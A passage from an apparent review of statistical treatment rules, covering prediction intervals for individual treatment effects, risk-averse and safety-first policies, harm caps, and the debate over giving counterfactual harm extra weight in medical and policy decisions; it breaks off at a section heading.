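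Suppose the ranges for a new person are 60 to 90 with treatment and 50 to 80 without it. The effect lies between 60 − 80 = −20 and 90 − 50 = +40. For someone in the study who received the treatment and scored 85, only the untreated outcome Y(0) is unknown, so the interval is +5 to +35. Lei and Candès also train a model on the study participants' intervals to predict intervals for new people. The predicted intervals are often much shorter than those found by subtracting the ranges, but they need a further calibration step to keep the guarantee.

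In a randomised trial with full compliance, at least 95 percent of 95 percent intervals will contain the person's effect, on average across the population, whatever the sample size and however badly the model fits. With observational data, this guarantee requires unconfoundedness and holds approximately if either the propensity scores or the predicted ranges are accurate. It does not apply at each x separately, and no method can guarantee that without modelling assumptions unless its intervals are uselessly wide. In simulations from *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026), intervals designed for 90 percent coverage contained 94.5 percent of effects overall but only 62.3 percent in the worst-covered group. Calibrating on people similar to the person being assessed raised coverage in the worst-covered group to 98 percent, though 4.7 percent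 of the intervals were then infinitely wide. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (2025) extends the method to repeated treatment, with a guarantee that weakens as the data depart from exchangeability, the condition that their order carries no information.

Lei and Candès suggest treating a patient if the whole interval is above zero, which they expect to produce fewer mistaken treatments. The intervals' guarantee holds only on average, so it gives limited protection. If only 10 percent of people have intervals above zero, the 5 percent of people whose intervals are allowed to be wrong could all be among them, and half of those treated might not benefit. The rule can also have a lower value than the first-best rule. In the training course example, where half the workers lose $40 a day and half gain $60, a 95 percent interval would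 have to include both figures, so the rule would enrol nobody and give up the average gain of $10. For yes-or-no outcomes, the intervals are often uninformative. A valid 95 percent interval for the severe patients has to run from −1 to +1, because the trial cannot exclude population B.

Shorter intervals require an assumption about the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0). *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) assumes a value for their correlation given x, and argues that for outcomes such as blood pressure it is naturally positive and often large. For example, say a drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points on average at some x, and both potential outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If they are independent, a 95 percent interval for the individual reduction runs from about −13 to +43. If their correlation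 is 0.8, the interval runs from about +3 to +27. Whether the drug appears to help nearly everyone at that x therefore depends on the assumed correlation.

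## Rules for a decision maker who dislikes risk

A planner may accept a lower mean outcome to avoid very bad outcomes. Risk can mean the spread of outcomes under each treatment, such as how much pay varies among workers who take a training course. It can also mean the spread of individual effects, such as how many workers the course leaves worse off. Unconfoundedness and overlap identify the spread of outcomes, which depends only on the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), but not the spread of effects, which depends on their joint distribution.

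A treatment can be risky in one sense and not in the other. The two product versions in the example have equal click rates and so equally spread outcomes, but the new version may hurt nobody or half the users. A treatment that adds 100 points to half the population and nothing to the rest hurts nobody but can make outcomes far more unequal.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the spread of outcomes never changes the decision. The recovery rate determines the whole distribution, so anyone who prefers recovery will choose the treatment with the higher rate, however much they dislike risk. Such a planner would treat the clinic's severe patients, but one who worries about individual effects might not, because the treatment could hurt up to 30 percent of those patients.

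### The safety-first rule

Cerulli and Caracciolo adapt a principle that the economist A. D. Roy proposed for investors in 1952, which is to minimise the chance of a return below some acceptable level. The planner chooses a threshold y* and maximises

P(Y(π(X)) ≥ y*).

This is the ordinary value of a rule when the outcome is whether a person passes the threshold. The best rule therefore gives each group the treatment with the higher chance of passing. If Y(a) is normally distributed at x with mean μₐ(x) and standard deviation σₐ(x), that chance is

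P(Y(a) ≥ y* | X = x) = Φ( (μₐ(x) − y*) / σₐ(x) ).

Since Φ is an increasing function, the rule treats when

(μ₁(x) − y*) / σ₁(x) > (μ₀(x) − y*) / σ₀(x).

The same comparison works for other distributions if Y(1) and Y(0) have the same shape and differ only in mean and standard deviation. When the threshold is zero, the rule compares the ratio of mean to standard deviation, μ/σ, under each treatment. This ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio that investors use. Cerulli and Caracciolo also try μ/σ², but they derive only μ/σ from the safety-first principle.

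The ratio can mislead when treated and untreated outcomes have distributions of different shapes. Suppose untreated outcomes are normal with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and treatment adds 100 for a random half of people. The mean rises to 80 and the standard deviation to 51, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6. A planner who relied on the ratio would withhold a treatment that hurts nobody and slightly raises the chance of passing zero. A safer approach is to recode each outcome as 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 if not, then estimate the CATE for the recoded outcome. This requires neither normality nor an estimate of σ.

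Estimates of σ can also fail. Cerulli's software estimates the variance by subtracting the square of the predicted mean of Y from the predicted mean of Y², which can give a negative number. In the demonstration with 56 students, Cerulli replaced negative variances with 0.01, which makes a treatment look almost riskless where the estimate failed. The reported loss from using μ/σ was 20.03 points, but it fell to 5.45 when Cerulli instead dropped the students with negative variances. The two figures describe different groups, however, and dropping those students also raised the risk-neutral rule's value from 124 to 196.

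### Testing the rule on two normal distributions

In Cerulli and Caracciolo's simulation, with means of 75 and 30 and standard deviations of 65 and 10, the choice depends on the threshold.

| Threshold y* | Chance of passing with treatment | Chance of passing without treatment | Safety-first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 99.9% | Treat no one |
| 10 | 84.1% | 97.7% | Treat no one |
| 21.8 | 79.3% | 79.3% | Either |
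| 30 | 75.6% | 50.0% | Treat everyone |
| 50 | 65.0% | 2.3% | Treat everyone |

The two chances are equal when (75 − y*)/65 = (30 − y*)/10, which gives y* = 1200/55, or about 21.8. At a threshold of zero, the rule treats no one and gives up an expected gain of 45. At thresholds above 21.8, it matches the risk-neutral rule.

A high threshold can make the rule favour risk. At a threshold of 50, it would still treat everyone if the mean treated outcome were 25, below the untreated mean of 30. Treated outcomes vary so widely that treated people would have a 35 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, compared with 2.3 percent for untreated people.

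Cerulli and Caracciolo point out that the risk-neutral rule can differ greatly from the individual oracle rule when outcomes are very uncertain. The safety-first rule protects people from low outcomes but does not identify those whom treatment would hurt, and in this example it is no closer to the oracle. If Y(1) and Y(0) are independent, treatment hurts about 25 percent of people, so the safety-first rule, which treats no one, agrees with the oracle about 25 percent of the time, while the risk-neutral rule, which treats everyone, agrees about 75 percent of the time. Treating everyone agrees more often under any joint distribution, because the harm rate is at most 37 percent.

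Some treated people will have outcomes far below the mean, but if outcomes are independent across people, it is very unlikely that everyone will at once. The average outcome of 100 treated people would then have a standard deviation of only 6.5, so it would almost never fall below 30. This weakens the argument for caution based on a worst case in which treated outcomes fall far below their mean. A planner who cares only about the population average has little reason to worry about the spread unless outcomes move together, as when a drought hits every farm.

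Otherwise, the case for caution rests on concern for the people who end up with low outcomes. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) calls this concern inequality aversion and represents it by maximising the mean of φ(Y), where φ is an increasing function that flattens as Y rises. In the earlier training example, a course replaces a guaranteed $100 a day with an equal chance of $60 or $160. If φ is the square root, the planner values the course as much as a guaranteed $104 and enrols the workers. If φ is the logarithm, the course is worth about $98 to the planner, who does not enrol them. *Stable Policy Learning* also proposes a measure of regret that accounts for the further risk of learning a poor rule from an unlucky experimental sample.

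### Quantiles and the mean of the worst outcomes

A planner can also fix a percentile instead of a threshold and choose the option with the higher outcome at that percentile. In the normal example, the tenth percentile is −8.3 with treatment and 17.2 without it, so a planner who uses that percentile treats no one. A planner who uses the twenty-fifth percentile treats everyone, because the outcome there is 31.2 with treatment and 23.3 without it. The choice switches at about the twenty-first percentile, where both outcomes equal 21.8.

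The planner could also maximise a percentile of outcomes in the whole population. *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) discusses the objection that the decision for one group then depends on outcomes in other groups. For example, if everyone in the poorest tenth lives in one region, treatment decisions in other regions may leave the population's tenth percentile unchanged, and the planner would then be indifferent to them.

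A percentile also ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, instead maximise the mean outcome among the worst-off share α of the population:

W_α(π) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F_π⁻¹(t) dt,

where F_π⁻¹(t) is the outcome at quantile t when everyone follows rule π. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the lowest outcome. In the normal example, the mean of the worst quarter is −7.6 with treatment and 17.3 without it. For the worst half the figures are 23.1 and 22.0, so a planner concerned with the worst half would treat everyone.

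Unconfoundedness and overlap identify W_α, as they do the ordinary mean. If any rule based on x is allowed, the best one treats a group when

E[min{Y(1), η} | X = x] > E[min{Y(0), η} | X = x],

where η is the outcome that separates the worst-off share from everyone else under that rule. Gains above η do not count. Because η depends on the whole population, this criterion also links the decisions for different groups.

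Fan and colleagues applied the method to 30-month earnings in the Job Training Partnership Act study, using linear cut-offs in education and previous earnings to decide who was eligible.

| Group whose mean the rule maximises | Share eligible | Mean earnings, worst-off 25% | Mean earnings, worst-off 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 25% | 35% | $531 | $9,146 |
| Worst-off 50% | 83% | $495 | $9,588 |
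| Worst-off 80% | 87% | $467 | $9,662 |

Choosing the last rule instead of the first costs the worst-off quarter 12 percent of mean earnings, while the opposite choice costs the worst-off 80 percent only about 5 percent. Fan and colleagues therefore advise planners who want more equality to choose a small α.

That choice looks more expensive in dollars. The first rule raises mean earnings in the worst-off quarter by $63, or $16 per member of the whole population, but lowers mean earnings in the worst-off 80 percent by $515, or $412 per member of the population. The $63 gain is uncertain, because the estimates for the worst-off quarter have standard errors of $41 to $47. Different rules can also leave different people in the worst-off quarter, so the gain does not go to a fixed set of people.

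### Risk aversion between groups

In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, Burgh and Melo (2026) study treatments that people choose for unrecorded reasons, so unconfoundedness fails. They use an instrument to identify each group's mean outcomes, then average the worst-off share of those means. This criterion ignores the spread of outcomes within a group. In the normal example, where everyone has the same x, it would always favour treatment.

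If the planner can use any rule and has no budget limit, this kind of risk aversion never changes the decision. The first-best rule already gives every group its highest possible mean, so no other rule can raise the mean of the worst-off groups. Risk aversion of this kind matters only when a budget or a restricted class of rules forces the planner to choose between groups.

In Burgh and Melo's main application, a budget limits college subsidies to half of the 3,010 young men in a US survey. The outcome is the logarithm of hourly wages in 1976, and the instrument is whether the man's home county had a four-year college.

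| Planner maximises | Mean log wage | Mean of the worst-off quarter of predicted log wages | Black men subsidised | Other men subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 6.888 | 6.277 | 83% | 40% |
| Mean of the worst-off half | 6.820 | 6.445 | 99% | 35% |
| Mean of the worst-off quarter | 6.812 | 6.448 | 99.9% | 35% |
| Mean of the worst-off tenth | 6.804 | 6.445 | 100% | 35% |

Maximising the mean of the worst-off quarter lowers typical wages by about 7 percent overall but raises them by about 19 percent in that quarter. The criterion shifts subsidies towards Black men, without giving explicit weight to race, because they have lower predicted wages without college and larger estimated gains from it.

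The size of these effects is doubtful because the instrument predicts college completion only weakly, and because the estimate that Burgh and Melo use to set the average effect implies that completing college roughly quadruples wages. If a planner maximising the mean of the worst-off quarter had assumed unconfoundedness, the decision would have been different for 26 percent of the men.

In the job-training data, Burgh and Melo find that risk aversion changes nothing, but the share of people eligible under Fan and colleagues' rules ranges from 35 to 87 percent. One difference is that Fan and colleagues take into account the variation in earnings among people with the same records.

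Both methods need more data when the planner focuses on a smaller group, because fewer records are informative about it. Burgh and Melo bound the regret relative to the best rule in the class under the planner's own criterion. Their bound is ten times as large when that criterion is the mean for the worst-off tenth as when it is the overall mean.

### The farm-subsidy study

Cerulli and Caracciolo apply their mean-to-deviation rules to European Union farm subsidies, using 31,866 observations of 9,336 Italian arable farms from 2010 to 2022. The treatment is a low, medium or high direct payment per hectare, with about a third of the observations at each level. The stated outcome is net farm output, excluding subsidies, in thousands of euros per hectare.

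| Rule | Reported value of actual payments | Reported value of optimal payments | Share of payments that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest μ (risk-neutral) | 11.68 | 13.63 | 0.31 |
| Highest μ/σ | 7.80 | 11.16 | 0.31 |
| Highest μ/σ² | 6.34 | 11.12 | 0.31 |

They conclude that actual payments are inefficient whatever the planner's attitude to risk. They interpret the lower optimal values in the last two rows as the social loss from caution, which would be about 2.5, or 18 percent of the risk-neutral optimum.

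These levels may be unreliable. The value of the actual payments should equal the farms' average output, which does not depend on the planner's attitude to risk, yet the reported value falls from 11.68 to 6.34. In the paper's summary table, average output is 1.54, and 11.68 is the average machine power in kilowatts per hectare. Cerulli and Caracciolo describe machinery as a covariate, but their results tables do not list it as one. The analysis may have used machine power as the outcome by mistake, in which case the results would not concern farm output.

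The match rate is also weaker evidence of inefficiency than it seems. With three equally common payment levels, recommendations unrelated to the actual payments would match them about a third of the time. The low rate therefore suggests that actual payments have little relation to the estimated optimum, but it does not show how much output is lost as a result. The optimal rules have no budget limit, so they could recommend the high payment for more farms than the current budget allows.

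The safety-first argument also does not justify using μ/σ here. Every farm in the data had positive output, so all three payment levels would appear equally safe at a threshold of zero. A planner would need a higher threshold, such as the output a farm needs to stay in business.

### Quantiles of the individual effect

Under Cui and Han's rule for the second kind of risk, a planner treats people with characteristics x when the q-quantile of Y(1) − Y(0) at x is at least zero. For continuous outcomes, the planner therefore treats a group when the treatment would hurt at most a share q of its members. Cui and Han call a planner with a low q "prudent" and one with a high q "negligent".

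At q = 0.5, the rule follows a majority vote in which each person votes for the treatment if it would help them. Cui and Han prove that, for continuous outcomes, no other rule based on x agrees with the individual oracle rule for a larger share of people, though other rules can have a higher value. This median rule would reject the earlier policy that costs 99 workers $10 each and brings one worker $2,000, even though the policy's mean effect is positive.

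A quantile of individual effects can differ from the difference between the same quantiles of Y(1) and Y(0), because different people may be at that quantile in the two distributions. In the normal example, treatment raises the twenty-fifth percentile of outcomes by 7.9, but the twenty-fifth percentile of individual effects could be anywhere from about −23.6 to +25.7.

Cui and Han handle this ambiguity by minimising the largest possible regret relative to the rule that uses the true quantile. At q = 0.25, a planner using this criterion treats everyone, because 25.7 is slightly larger than 23.6. If the planner can randomise treatment, it treats about 52 percent of people. The data determine the decision only when q lies outside the range of possible harm rates, which runs from 0.14 to 0.37. The planner should not treat if q is below that range and should treat if q is above it.

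Assumptions about the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) can narrow the range. Cui and Han favour assuming positive dependence between the two, and apply this assumption to six workers from the job-training data at q = 0.25. It changes the decision for four of them. In principle, adding an assumption can only narrow an interval, but for two of the six workers the new interval lies entirely outside the old one, so estimation error must have affected these results.

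They also apply the method to the study of right heart catheterisation, with days until death as the outcome. Among the male patients they plot, the rule recommends the catheter more often as q rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The decisions at q = 0.5 are similar to those based on the CATE, which suggests that a few extreme effects do not drive the average.

### Caps on harm

A planner who wants to limit harm can maximise the mean outcome subject to a cap on the harm rate. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) describes such a method by Li and colleagues. The method tightens Kallus's bounds under the untestable assumption that Y(1) and Y(0) are not negatively correlated.

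This assumption can change how many patients the clinic can treat under the cap. At the original clinic, the first-best rule could hurt up to 30 percent of severe patients, or 15 percent of all patients. To guarantee a cap of 10 percent of all patients, the clinic could treat only two-thirds of the severe patients, chosen by lottery, and about 17 fewer patients per 1,000 would recover. If Y(1) and Y(0) are not negatively correlated among severe patients, the treatment hurts at most 18 percent of them, or 9 percent of all patients, so the clinic could treat every severe patient.

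Ek and Zachariah cap a different quantity, the share of treated people who have a bad outcome. They reason that these people suffer the side effects without benefiting. This share involves only outcomes under treatment, so unconfoundedness and overlap identify it. To allow for hidden confounding, their method uses a limit on how far the odds of treatment could be wrong, similar to Γ in the marginal sensitivity model. If the error is within that limit and the fitting of the rule meets a technical condition, the method keeps the share below the cap with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, even in a finite sample.

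This cap can exclude people who have much to gain. In Ek and Zachariah's example, patients are between 30 and 80 years old. Without treatment, 80 percent have a bad outcome at every age. With treatment, the risk rises steadily from zero at age 30 to 50 percent at age 80. Suppose ages are evenly spread and the planner caps bad outcomes among treated patients at 15 percent. The best rule then treats only patients under 60. Older patients go untreated even though treatment would cut their average risk from 80 to 40 percent, and bad outcomes in the whole population rise to 41 percent, compared with 25 percent if everyone were treated.

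## Whether harm to individuals should count beyond the average

Treating the clinic's severe patients produces 400 recoveries per 1,000 in both population A and population B. In A, the treatment saves 100 patients and hurts nobody. In B, it saves 400 and prevents recovery in 300 others. A risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the total, is indifferent between A and B. Some statisticians and computer scientists think a physician should prefer A, since causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Their critics reply that nobody could ever tell A from B, and that a physician who tries to act on the difference will save fewer people.

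### A heavier weight on harm

Ben-Michael and colleagues start from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People who would not turn it often hold that killing is worse than letting die, and the medical maxim "first, do no harm" can be read the same way.

To represent this view, they use a counterfactual utility, a score for each decision that depends on both of a person's potential outcomes. Let g be the gain from treating someone the treatment helps, l the loss from treating someone it hurts, and c the cost of treatment:

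| Kind of patient | Score for treating, relative to not treating |
|---|---|
| Helped by the treatment | g − c |
| Hurt by the treatment | −l − c |
| Recovers either way | −c |
| Does not recover either way | −c |

The share helped at x equals τ(x) plus the harm rate h(x), so the average score favours treatment when

τ(x) ≥ [(l − g)/g] × h(x) + c/g.

If harm and benefit have equal weight, the harm rate doesn't affect the treatment decision. If harm has more weight, the CATE needed to justify treatment rises with the harm rate, so the planner may treat one group and not another with the same CATE. If benefit has more weight and treatment is free, the required CATE falls below zero, and the planner may treat a group that does worse on average with the treatment.

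Let λ be the extra weight on harm, so that l = (1 + λ)g. When treatment costs nothing, the planner treats if τ(x) ≥ λh(x). For the severe patients, τ is 0.1 and h is between 0 and 0.3. In the worst case, where h = 0.3, treatment is justified only if λ is at most one third. With a larger λ, the right decision depends on h, which the trial cannot identify. If harm counts double (λ = 1), the physician should treat severe patients only if treatment harms at most 10 percent of them.

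Ben-Michael and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by minimising the largest possible loss relative to some other rule. The choice of that rule changes the answer for the severe patients:

| Planner minimises the largest loss relative to | Treats severe patients if λ is at most |
|---|---|
| Treating nobody | 1/3 |
| The best rule for a planner who knew the harm rate | 2/3 |
| Treating everyone | No limit |

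In the second row, treating could lose 0.3λ − 0.1 if the patients come from population B, while not treating could lose 0.1 if they come from population A. These possible losses are equal when λ is 2/3. In the third row, the comparison is treating everyone in the group, so treating everyone cannot lose anything. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, the recommended rules varied substantially with both the weight and the comparison.

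A planner who gives harm extra weight must also choose the default against which harm is measured. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build this choice into their definition. If Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that she could have given to Bob, she has not harmed him unless she was obliged to give them to him. In that case, the proper comparison is with a world in which he has the clubs, so keeping them harms him.

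The default matters at the clinic too. Suppose the physician knows that the severe patients come from population B, and counts harm double. If the default is no treatment, treating would help 40 percent and hurt 30 percent. The harm counts as 60, which outweighs the benefit of 40, so the physician leaves them untreated. If the default is treatment, withdrawing it would help 30 percent and hurt 40 percent. The harm counts as 80, which outweighs the benefit of 30, so the physician keeps treating the same patients.

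### Fewer recoveries, and harms that nobody observes

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Their main argument is that, among rules that use only x, treating where τ(x) is positive produces the most recoveries, so a planner who departs from that rule to avoid harm will get fewer recoveries.

Dawid and Senn illustrate the loss with the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, where the treatment helps 49 percent and hurts 21 percent. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, the weighted harm of 63 exceeds the benefit of 49, so the planner treats no men. Of every 1,000 men, 210 then recover, instead of the 490 who would recover if all were treated. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could call this ethical.

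The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the assumption that only the number of recoveries matters, which defenders of the extra weight deny. Still, it shows that a planner using this weight gives up 490 recoveries per 1,000 men to avoid preventing 210 others.

Dawid and Senn also object that the harm is unobservable, even after treatment. An auditor could count recoveries under each rule but could not check whether a rule had reduced this kind of harm. They also doubt that a treated patient's Y(0) exists, since a definite answer to what would have happened without treatment seems to require a fully deterministic universe. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defines counterfactual probabilities for partly random outcomes. This removes the need for determinism, but the harm is still unobservable.

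Sarvet and Stensrud dispute this reading of the medical maxim. Under their alternative definition, interventionist harm, a physician harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a lower expected outcome than another option, given what the physician can know about that patient. They draw on a standard medical ethics text in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress judge the imposition of risk by a standard of due care. Suppose two drugs have the same death rate in trials, and doctors accept both. A physician who prescribes the second has met the standard, even if some patients who die on it would have lived on the first. Avoiding harm in the medical sense therefore cannot mean never causing an outcome that another treatment would have prevented.

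This argument shows that medical ethics allows some counterfactual harm. Such harm may still deserve extra weight, because a standard that permits both drugs also lets a physician prefer the established one.

### Mueller and Pearl's reply

Mueller and Pearl answer that a planner who looks only at average effects can miss that a treatment harms some people. In their example, men and women have identical trial results, and it takes an analysis of response types using both trial and non-trial data to show that the treatment hurts some of the men.

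Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, respond that the comparison is uneven, because Mueller and Pearl gave the non-trial data to one analysis and not to the other. An analysis of averages can use the same data by conditioning on the treatment each man would choose:

| Men who would choose | Share | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without treatment | Average effect |
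|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| No treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The second group accounts for all the harm, since 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.21. The averages also show that the harm occurs in a group that a physician can identify by asking about intended treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree in this way. If the data establish that the treatment hurts someone, they also establish that it lowers the average outcome in the whole population or in some group defined by intended treatment.

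Sarvet and Stensrud's theorem concerns whether the data prove that harm exists. A planner who gives harm extra weight also cares about harm that the data neither prove nor rule out. For the severe patients, a trial alone proves no harm under either analysis, but a planner who counts harm double might still withhold the treatment because the harm rate could be 30 percent. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore answer the claim that planners need counterfactuals to detect harm, but their theorem does not affect the argument over how much harm should count.

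### Which scores the data can identify

Koch and Imai show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that data identify an expected counterfactual utility if and only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. A planner needs only the difference in expected utilities to compare rules, so the utility may also include a term that involves several potential outcomes, provided that this term does not depend on the decision and therefore cancels out.

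For two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, the scores for the helped and the hurt must together equal the scores for the two kinds of patient whom treatment does not affect. In the table of scores above, this requires

(g − c) + (−l − c) = −2c,

which holds only if g = l. Any extra weight on harm, however small, therefore makes the comparison of rules unidentifiable in general. One way out is to assume that the treatment hurts nobody. Every utility is then additive, but the extra weight no longer affects any decision.

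Koch and Imai also prove that with two treatments, any additive counterfactual utility ranks rules in the same order as some ordinary utility based on realised outcomes alone. A planner choosing whether to treat therefore gains nothing from using an additive counterfactual utility.

With three or more options, additive utilities can express something new. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention, and regrets being harsher than necessary. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 10 to a new crime, 1 to supervision and 1.4 to detention, and adds a loss of 1 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. Suppose also that detention prevents all crime and that 90 percent of people commit no crime under supervision.

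| Share who would commit no crime if released | Expected loss, release | Expected loss, supervision | Expected loss, detention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.4 + 0.75 = 2.15 | Supervision |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 1.4 + 0.50 = 1.90 | Detention |

The choice between supervision and detention depends on what would happen under release, even though the judge does not choose release in either group. No ordinary loss can reproduce this, because the outcomes under supervision are the same in both groups, as are the outcomes under detention. The expected losses are still identifiable because each term involves only one potential outcome. But an extra penalty for a decision that causes a crime another option would have prevented depends on two potential outcomes of the same person, so its average is not identifiable.

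### Russian roulette

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that weighting harm more heavily than benefit can lead to absurd choices even when every probability is known. In their example, a person must play one round with a six-chamber revolver but may switch to a seven-chamber one, each loaded with one bullet. Switching raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7. They treat the outcomes with the two revolvers as independent and count a death caused by switching twice as heavily as a life saved by it.

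| Outcome with six chambers | Outcome with seven chambers | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Survives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Survives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |

The average score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the person should keep the more dangerous gun. In the notation above, switching has an average effect of 1/42 and a harm rate of 5/42. Any λ above 1/5 therefore gives the same recommendation.

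The harm rate here comes from the assumption of independence. If everyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the other, switching would harm nobody and would be the better choice whatever weight is given to harm. The two survival rates alone are consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 1/7.

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the absurdity to the assumption that each player has a fixed outcome for each gun, when the outcome actually depends on the spin of the cylinder. They propose first calculating each player's chance of survival under each gun, then applying the asymmetric weights. Switching then raises every player's chance by 1/42, which gives a score of 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84, so the recommendation is to switch.

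Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the one sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new one fails in the one seventh who have an unrelated condition. The probabilities match those of the two guns, but particular people would live under the old antidote and die under the new one because of their genes. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that someone might give these deaths extra weight.

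Another example from Gelman and Mikhaeil falls between these two cases. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, but it could instead lose those whose number is divisible by seven. Each customer's number determines in advance whether they would leave, but the numbers are as arbitrary as the spin of a revolver's cylinder. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that the right model depends on why the planner wants to give harm extra weight.

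### Axioms for potential outcomes

Koch and colleagues reply that, with the same numbers, choosing the option with the worse average outcome looks reasonable in court. Suppose that five in six arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and six in seven would avoid it under cash bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14 percent of arrestees and causes it for 12 percent. A judge who thinks state coercion needs a stronger justification than release does could still prefer release.

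However, the judge could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by treating bail as a burden that outweighs its 1/42 reduction in rearrests. Koch and colleagues note that an ordinary utility with a large enough penalty term would favour the six-chamber option. The court case makes the decision look sensible but does not show that the judge needs a counterfactual utility to justify it.

Their formal reply concerns the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The axioms describe preferences between lotteries:

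- Completeness: the decision maker can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers the first to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixtures of the best and worst are better than the second and others are worse.

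Gelman and Mikhaeil point out that utilities that depend on unrealised outcomes can violate these axioms. Koch and colleagues agree that this is so if a lottery's prizes are realised outcomes. They instead define a prize as the decision together with all of a person's potential outcomes and recorded characteristics. On these larger prizes, preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Adding a further axiom narrows the class:

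| The planner is also indifferent to | Resulting utility | Identifiable under unconfoundedness and overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Any counterfactual utility | Not in general |
| How the potential outcomes go together | Additive | Yes |
| All outcomes under options not chosen | Ordinary | Yes |

The second row shows what Koch and Imai's identification result means in terms of preferences. A planner who does not care whether the patients come from population A or population B can learn the value of a rule from data.

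The theorem shows that caring about outcomes that did not happen need not be incoherent. It gives no reason to care about them, since a very wide range of concerns satisfies the axioms once the concern is part of the prize. Koch and colleagues offer some evidence that people have such concerns. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility of money explains both choices, because the second pair only divides the chances in the first by four. A utility that includes regret over the option not taken can explain them. But evidence of how people choose does not show how a physician should choose.

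Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. The original score covers only definite outcomes, so applying it to probabilities requires a new formula, and many formulas agree with the original score. With survival chances p₀ and p₁ under the old and new guns, one such formula is

0.5 × (1 − p₀)p₁ − p₀(1 − p₁),

which gives −1/21 again and recommends the worse gun. The version that recommends the better gun always chooses the option with the higher chance of survival, at any weight. It avoids the absurd result by giving up the asymmetry that motivated the score.

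### Three treatments in a circle

Another problem arises with more than two treatments. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1, death (1/6 of patients) | 4, latent tuberculosis (5/6) | 3.5 |
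| Strong antibiotics | 2, extensive drug resistance (1/2) | 5, cure with side effects (1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, milder drug resistance (5/6) | 6, cure without side effects (1/6) | 3.5 |

A hospital could compare treatments in pairs and switch to a new one if it helps at least as many patients as it hurts. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. These ranges cover every possible joint distribution of the outcomes, so the rule produces a cycle however the outcomes are related. If the hospital followed the first two comparisons in turn, it would end up giving weak antibiotics, which are worse than no treatment for at least 2/3 of its patients.

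The circle arises partly because the comparison ignores the size of each gain or loss. Comparing mean ranks, or the means of any other fixed score for each outcome, never produces a circle.

Koch and colleagues reply that a hospital choosing among three treatments should score all three at once. Each option then gets a single number, and numbers cannot form a circle. But the ranking of two options may now depend on the third. Suppose the three outcomes are independent, and score each option by the expected number of alternatives it beats:

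| Options available | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two only | 0.42 | 0.58 | – |
| All three | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When the only options are strong antibiotics and no treatment, strong antibiotics rank first. When the hospital also considers weak antibiotics, no treatment ranks first and weak antibiotics rank last. The hospital might defend this reversal, but it would have to explain to patients why a drug it will not prescribe affects the choice between the other two options.

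Koch and colleagues also give the condition under which paired comparisons never form a cycle, whatever the joint distribution. The utility must equal an ordinary utility of the realised outcome plus a term that does not depend on the planner's choice. Such a utility ranks the two options as the ordinary one does, so it cannot give harm extra weight.

### A decision without an exact harm rate

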